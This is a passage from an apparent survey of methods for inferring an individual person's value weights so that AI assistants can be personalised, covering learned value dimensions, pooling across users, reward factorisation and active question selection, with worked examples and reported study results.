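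The developers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the participants' weights, the overlap fell to 61.1% and first-choice accuracy to 31.8%, so knowing what people said they valued helped considerably. A pooled model would have been harder to beat, because it could have learned which actions are popular. Removing the match between score and weight reduced the overlap to 68.9%, so that part of the formula improved the predictions despite its odd treatment of dangers.

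A network like *ValuePilot*'s needs new training data whenever someone adds a value. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with *few-shot comparative regression*, in which a general language model scores the responses. For each attribute, the prompt contains a definition, five scored examples chosen for their similarity to the new case, and all the candidate responses together. The model gives its reasoning and then scores each response from 0 to 100.

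On a set of moral questions, the attributes were care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Scoring the responses together and including examples each helped slightly. With one small model, accuracy across all possible targets was 54.6% when it scored each response separately without examples, 55.8% when it scored them together, and 56.2% when it also had examples.

Keeping the scoring separate from the choice had a larger effect. When Adams and colleagues described the target profile to a language model and let it choose directly, it tended to choose responses that scored high on everything, even if the profile called for low scores. With a 70-billion-parameter model, choosing directly gave 54.8% accuracy on the moral questions and 57.2% on a second dataset about qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Scoring the responses first gave 58.9% and 68.4%. Guessing would give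 50% on the second dataset, which has two responses per question. The system can also apply any profile to the same scores without running the model again.

The profiles in these tests were artificial, and they were targets rather than weights. The system picks the response whose scores are nearest to the target. This makes sense for verbosity, where people may want a moderate amount, but less sense for honesty and kindness. If the system took Ruth's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 as a target, it would prefer the plain verdict, which scores 0.9 and 0.2, to a reply with a perfect score on both. Adams and colleagues leave weighted trade-offs to future work, but a system could put the same scores into a weighted sum.

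### Dimensions proposed by a language model

A fixed list can miss what matters in a particular setting. Six household values would be little help in predicting which film someone wants to watch. The method in *From Weights to Words* starts from a collection of options and produces both the list and the scores, in five stages:

1. The system samples pairs of options, from very similar to very different ones, so that they cover many kinds of disagreement.
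2. A language model writes several reasons for choosing each side of each pair.
3. The model groups the reasons into themes and turns the main themes into a small number of dimensions. Each gets a name, a description of its low and high ends, and a sketch of the kind of person who prefers each end.
4. For each dimension, the model compares pairs of options and decides which one is higher, or that the difference is negligible. A Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into a score for every option.
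5. A regression finds the direction in the 4,096-number embedding space that best predicts those scores.

After the last stage, the system can score a new option from its embedding without running the language model again. For each choice, it projects the difference between the options' embeddings onto the dimensions, which reduces 4,096 numbers to ten. It then fits only ten weights for each person.

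For everyday moral dilemmas, the ten dimensions were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure. This is a strange list of moral values, because kindness and fairness are missing and honesty appears only as part of moral integrity. One reason may be that Wojtowicz and colleagues selected the ten from a longer list by how much the options varied along each, and options can vary a lot along a dimension that doesn't matter much to anyone.

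They measured how much of the variation between options each list captured. For dilemmas, the ten dimensions captured 15% of the variation, which was 58% of the most that any ten directions could capture. For films, the ten dimensions also captured 15%, which was 47% of the maximum. The method did much worse on responses written by language models, the case closest to Ruth's drafts. For these responses, 15 dimensions captured 6% of the variation, which was 14% of the maximum, and the dimensions overlapped more with one another.

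#### What the ten dimensions added

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, meaning that they published their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 participants considered moral dilemmas and answered the question "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" In the other, 449 participants chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers tested each model by using it to predict one of a participant's choices from the other 19.

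About a third of the participants in each experiment only made choices. For them, the researchers compared a model using the ten named dimensions with one using ten random directions in the embedding space. The named-dimension model predicted held-out choices better, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It improved steadily as choices accumulated, while the random model hardly improved. Both models had ten weights to fit, so the difference came from which directions they used.

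Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Principal component analysis is a stronger one, and it finds the ten directions along which the options vary most without using a language model. The named dimensions predicted better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, then, the names made the weights readable with little change in accuracy. The comparison with random directions also doesn't show how much the models learned about individuals. If most people prefer the same side of a dilemma, a model fitted to one person's choices can do well by learning that shared preference, and a single model fitted to everyone's choices might do as well.

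#### What people's edits added

After each choice, the system showed the other participants three inferences they could correct, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change the level of each one, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system averaged this feedback into a starting guess for the person's weights and penalised estimates that differed from it, as in the formula with w0 in the previous section.

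The table compares each model that used the edits with one that used the same dimensions and choices but not the edits. Participants also saw each model's summary of their preferences and rated which summary they preferred on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the model that used the edits.

| Experiment | What participants could do | Gain in held-out accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the summary with edits |
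|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Change the level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Three of the four gains in accuracy were statistically significant. The exception was the group that could keep or remove inferences about films. These participants clearly preferred the summary that used their edits and rated the corresponding model's predictions as more accurate, but that model did not predict their choices significantly better. A person's approval of a profile is therefore poor evidence that the profile is right. Participants may have preferred the summary because it repeated statements they had just approved. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that tastes in films are easier to put into words than moral priorities, which would fit the larger preferences for the summaries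 in the film experiment.

The edits helped most when the system had only a few choices to learn from, and the advantage shrank as more came in. This is what one would expect of a good starting guess, and it makes edits attractive for new users. But the accuracy gains depend on how heavily the system relies on the edits. The setting used during the experiment relied on them too heavily, and the gains in the table come from settings chosen afterwards using other participants' data. The summaries that participants judged used the original setting. A new domain would need a small pilot study to find suitable settings.

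### Similarity instead of a list

A system can also learn what someone values without naming any dimensions, if it has a measure of how alike actions are. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot that steals some candy and gets a mild penalty. It should learn to avoid other actions that people consider similar, including much worse ones, without trying them. They propose that an agent learns human values faster and more safely if its judgements of similarity resemble people's.

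A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the agent knows that one theft has a value of −1 and another −2. The similarity between the two is 0.5, on a scale where identical actions have a similarity of 1, and a third theft has a similarity of c to each of them. The standard formula they analyse, Gaussian process regression, then predicts the value of the third as

c × (−1 − 2)/(1 + 0.5).

If the agent treats the thefts as very similar, as humans do (c = 0.8), it predicts −1.6. If it treats them as mostly unrelated (c = 0.2), it predicts −0.4 and may steal again. The analysis suggests that errors about how new actions relate to familiar ones do more harm than errors about how familiar actions relate to each other.

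This approach resembles using a list of dimensions. When the system computes similarity from scores on ten dimensions, predicting by similarity gives the same results as fitting ten weights with a penalty. Choosing a similarity measure also means deciding which differences between actions matter.

To test the idea, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions and collected people's ratings of them from 0 to 100 and judgements of how similar they were. They then built one agent for each of 16 embedding models and four GPT models. Each agent received only its model's table of similarities between the actions. For 1,000 steps, it chose from ten actions, drawn at random from 25 of the 50, and received a reward based on the human rating. It then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

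Agents with similarity tables closer to people's earned higher rewards in both phases and chose fewer actions rated below 50. As the analysis predicted, agreement about how similar the new actions were to the old ones mattered more than agreement about how similar the old ones were to each other. The researchers repeated the experiment with ratings of ten different aspects of value, including ethics, honesty and fairness, and found broadly the same pattern.

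The one exception was learning how difficult an action was, where more human-like similarities gave the agents no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends on each person's abilities, so a common human representation doesn't capture it. Human similarities were also not the best guide in a control test where the reward was the number of characters in the description, so human-like similarity helps specifically with human values.

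The results don't establish that an assistant could learn Ruth's values from a few answers. The agents received 1,000 rewards for 25 actions, an average of 40 per action, which is far more feedback than most users would give. For the ten aspects of value, the target was an average over 20 raters, so the agents learned what people in general think, not how one person's priorities differ. In a separate simulation of over 2,300 runs, which did vary the similarities directly, agents did worse as the similarities became less accurate. But the correct similarities in that simulation came from the moral scores the agents had to learn, so an agent with perfect similarities already had most of the information it was meant to learn.

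As a next step, Wynn and colleagues proposed testing whether matching one person's view of similarity helps an agent learn that person's values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues still list Wynn and colleagues' experiment among a small number of systems that learn how actions relate to values. In their own approach, they ask about each value directly.

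### Learning what a value means together with its weight

Value-system learning has two tasks. The system first learns the action scores from comparisons on one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more sustainable. It then learns a person's weights from that person's overall choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose example of a driver choosing between the city and the highway appears in the first section, describe both tasks in the same study.

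For the first task, the system has to learn how much more sustainable the highway is than the city route, because a weighted sum adds sustainability to efficiency. Knowing which route is more sustainable would be enough only if sustainability were the only value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask for the strength of each difference. They prove that, if training succeeds and a chain of comparisons connects all the examples, the learned scores equal the true ones apart from an added constant, which cancels out whenever the system compares two options.

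A weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, so an error in the scores can distort the weights. If a scoring network halves every difference in honesty, Ruth's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are inferred as 0.75 and 0.25, although the predictions are still correct.

A network that confuses two values does more damage. Say it treats tact as slightly dishonest, so that its honesty score is the true honesty score minus half the kindness score. Ruth's real total is 0.6 × honesty + 0.4 × kindness. In terms of the faulty score, exactly the same total is

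0.6 × (faulty honesty score) + 0.7 × kindness.

The system would infer that Ruth puts kindness first. Held-out accuracy could not reveal the mistake, because the wrong weights and the wrong scores together predict every choice as well as the right ones do. The mistake would matter if someone showed Ruth her weights, compared them with Karim's, or later replaced the scoring network with a better one and kept the old weights. If the network's errors vary from case to case, for example because it confuses honesty with brevity, the predictions will also be less accurate.

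Estimates of the weights can still be accurate when the scores contain small errors. In a simulation of firefighters who balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learned the scores from 10,000 comparisons for each value. The learned scores ordered over 98% of test pairs correctly for every set of weights they tried. The weights they then estimated from those scores were within about 0.002 of the true weights. For example, they estimated weights of 0.201 and 0.800 for a simulated firefighter whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

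Accurate scores don't guarantee accurate weights, though. In a simulation based on Shanghai's road network, the scores were almost perfect, but a driver whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency was inferred to have weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The driver was indifferent to sustainability but seemed to care about it somewhat, because driving on fast roads also tends to use less fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes.

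In the study of societies, a system learns the scores and the weights together for a whole population. Each simulated person compares pairs of behaviours on every value separately and also says which they prefer overall. The system learns one set of scores for everybody and sorts people into groups with similar weights. When these two aims conflict, it prioritises getting the scores right.

In one test, 15 simulated firefighters each had one of five sets of weights. The learned scores agreed with the firefighters' answers about each value 97% of the time for professional practice and 95% for saving lives. The system found four groups in eight of ten runs and all five in the other two. An existing method's scores agreed 86% and 92% of the time, and it found only two groups in half its runs and never found all five. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the existing method's scores were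 not detailed enough to tell the firefighters apart. This fits the idea that bad scores hide differences between people, but the two methods differ in other ways too, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

Learning scores in this way takes thousands of comparisons, far more than one user would provide. It is practical only if people broadly agree on what each value means, so that a system can learn the scores from many people and only the weights from Ruth. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think people nearly agree in many areas, such as medicine. The exception for difficulty in Wynn and colleagues' experiment suggests that this agreement doesn't extend to every dimension. Nor would the agreement include the user who thinks that evasions are unkind because friends find out about them. The system would have to ask her more questions to learn her kindness scores as well as her weights.

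## How do other people's answers help with a new person?

Because Ruth had given only two answers, her estimated weights depended heavily on the system's starting guess. Asking her more questions would help, but a system that has served many people can also use their answers to improve the guess. If most users care more about honesty than kindness, and those who care about honesty tend to care about fairness too, the starting guess for Ruth can reflect both patterns.

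### The group average as a starting guess

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which learns about individuals and their group together. It assumes that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution for the group:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g).

Here w_i is the list of person i's weights and w_g is the group's average weight on each value dimension. Σ_g is the covariance matrix, a table of how much people differ on each dimension and which weights tend to rise and fall together. The system infers w_g, Σ_g and each person's weights at the same time from everybody's answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula to model their choices.

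For one person, this works like the penalised estimate described earlier, with the group average as the starting guess w0. The more people in the group agree about a value, the stronger the penalty that pulls each person's estimate towards the average.

Suppose the average weight on honesty in Ruth's group is 1, with a variance of 1 between people. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each of her answers as a noisy reading of her own weight, with a variance of 4. This is about as informative as a close choice between two replies that differ by one unit of honesty. After n answers, the estimate is

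(n × her average reading + 4 × the group average)/(n + 4).

The group therefore counts as much as four answers from Ruth. If her readings average 3, the estimate changes as follows:

| Answers from Ruth | Share of the estimate that comes from her own answers | Estimated honesty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 12 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 36 | 90% | 2.8 |

In a group that agreed more closely, with a variance of 0.25, the average would count as much as 16 answers, and Ruth's estimate after four answers would be only 1.4.

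The covariance matrix also lets an answer about one value change the estimate for another. Suppose the weights on fairness and honesty have the same average and variance, and the correlation between them is 0.6. When Ruth's answers raise the estimate of her honesty weight from 1 to 2, the estimate of her fairness weight rises from 1 to 1.6, although she has answered no questions about fairness. Kim and colleagues give the example of a culture that values infants highly and so probably values pregnancy highly too.

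Kim and colleagues tested the model on data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. A session has 13 dilemmas, which combine 20 kinds of character with facts such as whether the pedestrians are crossing on a red light. They converted these details into 18 broader dimensions, such as *old*, *female* and *doctor*. They took groups of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight judgements and predicted the other five. Eight judgements are far too few to estimate 18 weights for each person separately.

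They compared the full model with three simpler ones:

- **One set of weights for everybody, on the original characters and facts.** This is a pooled model that has to learn the value of each kind of character separately.
- **One set of weights for everybody, on the 18 dimensions.** Its advantage over the previous model shows how much the broader dimensions help. The full model's advantage over this one shows how much individual weights help.
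- **Individual weights with no group.** One person's answers have no effect on anyone else's estimate, so the full model's advantage shows how much the group helps.

The full model became more accurate as the group grew, even though each person still supplied only eight judgements. The model without a group did not improve. This is good evidence that other people's answers can help predict an individual's moral judgements. The comparison doesn't show whether the correlations between values contributed, because the model without a group had neither the correlations nor the group's average.

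### Learning shared factors from many people

Kim and colleagues chose their dimensions by hand. A system can instead learn a few scoring functions from many people's choices, and then estimate only how much a newcomer cares about each one. *PReF*, the method of Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, does this in five steps:

1. Many users compare the same pairs of responses. The system arranges their choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair.
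2. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a large table with a few patterns, gives every user and every pair a short list of numbers. Combining a user's list with a pair's list roughly reproduces that user's choice.
3. Starting from these numbers, the system trains a network to score responses from their text. It adjusts the network and the users' weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry, with a penalty on large weights. The network's outputs are the *base reward functions*.
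4. When a newcomer arrives, the system keeps the network fixed and fits only the newcomer's weights to their own choices.
5. The system uses the resulting weighted sum to steer a language model towards responses the newcomer should like, without retraining it.

The third step is delicate because the system has to learn both the functions and the weights that multiply them. Without the starting values from the second step, results varied much more between training runs on the same data. The fourth step is easier because the functions are fixed, which leaves an ordinary penalised Bradley–Terry fit with a single best solution. On one dataset, with 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six base functions.

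Like the faulty honesty score in the previous section, a base function can mix several values and still support accurate predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each function and asked it to label what the function measured. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind independently developed the same structure in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). They replace a language model's final layer with several outputs, called reward features, and train these together with each rater's weights on comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater number. For a new person, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, as in PReF.

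The rater numbers are essential. Barreto and colleagues also tried training an ordinary pooled reward model and refitting only its final layer to each newcomer. This predicted newcomers' choices no better than the unchanged pooled model did. A model trained without rater numbers seems not to learn the features on which people differ.

### Why the number of people matters

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error across the whole population. Suppose m raters give n answers each, and errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

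(1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is how much the error varies between one person's answers, on average, and B is how much the average error varies between people. Collecting more answers from each rater reduces W/n but leaves B unchanged. Even unlimited answers from a fixed set of raters can't reduce the bound to zero, because those raters may not be typical. Adding raters reduces the effect of both W and B.

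The table shows the bound for W = 0.09, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which are invented values.

| Raters | Answers from each | Total answers | Largest likely difference in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.013 |

A thousand answers from a thousand people give a better guarantee than ten thousand answers from a hundred people. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is lowest when each answer comes from a different person drawn from the population. But the bound only concerns how well the training data represent the population, and a system that fits personal weights still needs several answers from each person.

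Barreto and colleagues' main experiments used simulated raters, which each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The system did not receive these features and had to learn its own. After 10 answers from a new rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 answers in a prompt, did no better than chance. The system adapted well with 30 answers, and more answers helped only slightly.

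Barreto and colleagues then used existing reward models as the raters, since these had been trained on human preferences. Given 50 answers from a new reward model, the system matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But each reward model represented an average over many people, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for an individual.

### Other ways to describe a newcomer

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newcomer as a mixture of a few typical users, called prototypes. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of possible responses, and people prefer responses closer to their own point. The newcomer's point is an average of the prototypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version, that once the system has learned from enough people, the number of answers a newcomer must give grows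 with the number of prototypes and doesn't depend on the much larger number of dimensions in the text embeddings.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder network to convert a few of a new person's answers into a hidden vector, a list of numbers that describes the person. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input instead of using weights fitted to that person, so it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over the vector to represent uncertainty about the person.

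*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses *neural processes*, which also encode a person's answers. The encoder processes each answer separately and averages the results, so the system can accept any number of answers, including none.

*P-DPO*, from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), trains the language model without a separate reward model. It places a learned user embedding, a block of numbers specific to that user, in front of each prompt. Each user's embedding can be a weighted mixture of components that all users share, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*. Training combines two losses, one using each person's own embedding and one using a generic embedding for everybody. A person with no training data gets the generic embedding, so P-DPO initially treats newcomers alike.

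The next table gives results for the three methods that use a person's answers without retraining the shared model. The accuracy figures are for simulated preferences.

| Method | Simulated people | Answers from each person | Accuracy of pooled model | Accuracy with personal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Prefer either longer or shorter summaries | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| Variational preference learning | Prefer either helpfulness or honesty | 2 to 8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
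| Neural processes | Two groups that disagree about some options | 10 | About 75% | 97.2% |

These gains look large partly because there were only two kinds of people, so a few answers were enough to tell which kind someone was. When Poddar and colleagues used four kinds, accuracy with personal answers was 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the pooled model. The tasks also differed, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods.

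Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with two of these methods on the same simulated users, whose tastes combined two traits from a longer list. PReF scored 77% after five answers and 85% after 20, where chance is 50%. Variational preference learning started at 78% but levelled off at 80%, while PAL rose from 56% to 61%. PAL's poor result here, after its strong result on summary length, suggests that success on one simulated population does little to predict success on another.

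#### When the answers reveal little

Other people's data can't compensate for questions that don't separate one value from another. Kobalczyk and colleagues considered a population in which half the people always choose the more helpful response and half always choose the more honest one. If the correlation between helpfulness and honesty across responses is ρ, even the best possible method misclassifies a person after one answer with probability

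1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This is zero when ρ = −1, because the two kinds of people then always disagree. It is 25% when ρ = 0, about 37% when ρ = 0.7, and 50% when ρ = 1, where the answer reveals nothing.

The shared model has the same problem during training. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained one version on data where the more helpful response was the less honest one in half the pairs, and other versions on data where this was true of 75% or all of the pairs. The first version was significantly worse at adapting to people. To learn about Ruth from other users, a system therefore needs those users to have faced conflicts between values too.

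### What real users gained

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, using base functions it had learned from simulated users. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF estimated that volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version PReF had personalised. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

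This is encouraging for only 15 answers, but the volunteers might also have preferred a version rewritten to suit the average user. A better test of the personal weights would compare each volunteer's personalised response with one that used the group's average weights or another volunteer's.

In an experiment with 530 people, Kirk and colleagues found that P-DPO was only marginally better than fine-tuning on everyone's pooled preferences. PAL predicted people's choices between generated images with 70.0% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for an existing pooled model, on test data that neither had seen. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL can beat existing models even with a single prototype, so this gain isn't evidence that personalisation helped. They suspect that strict instructions made the annotators' choices more alike.

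### How much could personal tastes be worth?

The value of personalisation depends on how much people differ. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated this from more than 115,000 votes on LMArena. Like Kim and colleagues, they assumed that individual weights vary around a population average, but they did not model correlations between weights. Their dimensions included a response's accuracy, length and formatting, and which model wrote it.

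They found that averages hide a lot of disagreement. A user with average tastes would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users would prefer the one without. People differed most in their tastes for links, emoji and tables.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated *routing*, where a system chooses between responses from different language models. They collected responses from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimated distribution. They compared routing with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average score for these users.

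A router based only on the prompt and the responses had a predicted win rate of 54%, compared with 65% for one based on the user's tastes as well. The user's tastes accounted for 69% of the second router's gain, measured by the average improvement in the users' scores for the responses.

The 65% figure is for a router given each user's exact tastes. In a further simulation, the system started from the population average and learned from the user's choices. Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap in average score between the two routers, and 40 closed 58%, which gave a win rate of 60%. So other people's answers provided a useful start, but much of the gap remained even after 40 comparisons.

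Generating ten responses to every prompt also takes a lot of compute. When the system had to choose a model before seeing any responses, its win rate after 40 comparisons was only 54%, even though it used both the prompt and the user's past choices. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro about a user's known tastes worked better, with a predicted win rate of 68%, though much of this gain came from adding or omitting links.

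All these win rates are predictions from the fitted model, because Fradkin and colleagues collected no new human votes. They also treated every vote as if it came from a different person, because LMArena links only some votes to the same voter. Someone who wants a table today and plain text tomorrow would therefore look like two people with different tastes. If much of the variation comes from individuals changing what they want, a user's past choices will be less useful than the simulation suggests.

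### People unlike the training population

The main objection to pooling is that it can misjudge people who differ from those the system learned from. In the example with honesty weights, the estimate after four answers is halfway between the group average and Ruth's own readings. This halves the effect of random error in her readings, but it also halves the effect of any real difference between her and the group.

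With the same numbers, pooling reduces the expected squared error for anyone within about 1.7 standard deviations of the average, which is 92% of people if the group follows a bell curve. It increases that error for the other 8%, who have the most unusual priorities and may have the most to gain from an assistant that understands them.

Correlations between values can also mislead, in a way that resembles stereotyping. If Ruth cares a lot about honesty but little about fairness, her answers about honesty will still raise the model's estimate of her fairness weight, because people who value honesty usually value fairness too.

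One reply is that these mistakes are temporary. In the first table, Ruth's own answers make up 90% of the estimate after she has given 36, and a few questions about fairness would correct that weight too. Until then, ignoring other people's answers would leave most users worse off. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, a separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

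This reply works less well for shared factors, because more answers can't make up for a missing factor. For example, a user who listens to responses through a screen reader may dislike tables because they are hard to follow. If tables don't affect any of the learned functions, no set of weights can represent this preference.

PAL is more restrictive because a mixture can't go beyond its prototypes. If two prototypes placed 30% and 60% of their weight on honesty, a mixture of them couldn't represent someone who placed 80% on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest updating the prototypes as new people arrive. PReF and reward features don't restrict the weights in this way, so they could represent this person if their functions can detect honest responses.

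Using more learned features can help. Barreto and colleagues found that with at least 32 features, accuracy hardly fell as the simulated users' tastes became more varied, provided there were enough raters. Recruiting more people also makes the training data more likely to include unusual tastes. But their bound is on the average error over the population, so a model can serve a group that makes up 1% of users badly and still have a low average error.

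Another option is to use a narrower group, which Kim and colleagues suggest could be a country, a culture or a region. The group's average would be closer to many of its members, but the system would have fewer people to learn from, and someone can still be unusual within their own country.

There is little direct evidence on how well these remedies work. Barreto and colleagues drew their 500 test users from the same simulated population as their raters, so the test users were new but not unusual as a group. PReF is a partial exception, because it tested real volunteers using base functions that came from simulated people. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses, which suggests that some shared factors also apply to a different population, at least for style. But the 67% win rate is an average over 28 people, so it doesn't show how well the method worked for the most unusual of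 them.

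## What should the system ask?

Other people's answers give the assistant a better starting guess about Ruth, but only her own answers can show how she differs from them. If she will answer only five or ten questions, the assistant's choice of questions matters. *Active query selection* means choosing each question for what its answer should reveal about her weights.

The system keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. For each question it could ask, it calculates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty on average. It asks the question with the largest average reduction, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats the calculation to choose the next question.

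### Expected information gain

The usual measure of this reduction is the *expected information gain*, which is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If Ruth will pick draft a with probability p, the entropy of her answer is

H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when her answer is certain. The expected information gain is then

gain = H(average of P(a | w)) − average of H(P(a | w)),

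where both averages run over the possible weights w, using their current probabilities. The first term measures how unsure the system is about her answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew her weights, because her choices are noisy. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing her weights, and this is the part her answer can reduce.

The earlier example had three candidates for Ruth's weights on honesty and kindness: (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). We treat them as equally likely here. If the plain verdict is one unit more honest and one unit less kind, a difference of (1, −1), the system predicts a 50% chance that she picks it. The first term is then 1 bit and the second is 0.68 bits, so the gain is 0.32 bits. At (1, −2), the predicted chance is only 29%. The first term falls to 0.86 bits, but the second falls further, to 0.47 bits, so the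 gain rises to 0.39 bits.

| Difference in honesty and kindness | Gain before any answer (bits) | Gain after Ruth picks the plain verdict at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| (2, −1) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| (1, −1) | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The best question changes as answers come in. At the start, the questions at (1, −2) and (2, −1) are equally good. Once Ruth has picked the plain verdict at (1, −1), she is unlikely to have weights of (1, 3), so the system mainly needs to distinguish (3, 1) from (2, 2). The question at (1, −2) does this well, as the earlier example showed.

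The best question in the table removes only about a quarter of the initial uncertainty, which is 1.58 bits for three equally likely candidates. Questions that pose sharper conflicts reveal more. If both differences at (1, −1) were twice as large, the gain would rise from 0.32 to 0.58 bits, because her noise would be smaller relative to the gap between the drafts.

### Version-space selection

A simpler approach uses no probabilities. The *version space* is the set of all weights that agree with every answer so far, and a good question splits it roughly in half, like the midpoint questions described earlier for two weights. With more weights, the system usually takes a shortcut by fitting one set of weights to the answers and asking about the pair of options whose scores under those weights are closest.

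The two approaches can disagree. If the assistant's current estimate for Ruth is (2, 2), the two drafts at (1, −1) are tied, so version-space selection picks that question over (1, −2), although her answer would reveal less. The shortcut treats a close call as a sign that the system has something to learn, but if Ruth's weights really are (2, 2), she would choose at random however well the system knew her. Two almost identical drafts are also a close call under any weights, so her choice between them would be mostly noise.

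### When chosen questions beat random ones

Both approaches use early answers to choose later questions, so they can go wrong if the early answers are misleading. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that this is a particular risk with moral judgements. People may change their minds as they work through unfamiliar dilemmas, reason in ways that a weighted sum can't represent, or answer inconsistently.

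They tested these problems on simulated people, most of whom had weights between −1 and 1 on 3 to 15 features and answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. One system chose questions by information gain, one used version-space selection and one asked at random. At each step, the first two scored 1,000 random comparisons and asked the one with the best score. All three fitted the same kind of linear model to the answers, so they differed only in their questions. The researchers measured how often each fitted model agreed with the simulated person on 1,000 new comparisons. When the simulated people had stable weights and their answers followed a weighted sum of the features without noise, information gain and version-space selection both beat random questions in every case.

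**Changing preferences.** Some simulated people changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. They either began to rely only on the feature that had mattered most to them, went from using one feature to using all of them, or switched to completely new weights. With five features, information gain recovered well. It overtook random questions within 10 comparisons after an early switch to a single feature, and within 20 after a complete change of weights. With ten features and a later change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, for the rest of the session.

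All three systems were still fitting their models to out-of-date answers. The active systems were at a further disadvantage because they also used those answers to choose their next questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, but a designer would need to know roughly when people's judgements become stable. Smaller changes did less damage. When people went from using all the features to using their top four, or the reverse, both active methods recovered and beat random questions.

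Other simulated people didn't fit the system's model because they used if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 without caring about their exact age. With many features, information gain was only slightly better than random questions. With few features, both active methods were no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. The researchers also tested interactions, where the importance of one feature depends on another. Ruth, for example, might care about kindness mainly when a friend is already upset. The active methods still helped if there were few interactions compared with the number of features. Their advantage shrank as the person relied on more features that the system couldn't see.

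**Noisy answers.** The effect of noise depended on its source. In one version, the simulated person calculated the gap between two options correctly, then added a random error. Information gain beat random questions even when this error was large, and in one test with substantial noise it moved ahead after 20 comparisons. Version-space selection lost its advantage as the noise increased, perhaps because it favours comparisons between options of similar value. In the other version, the person's weights varied randomly between questions, and both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every level of noise.

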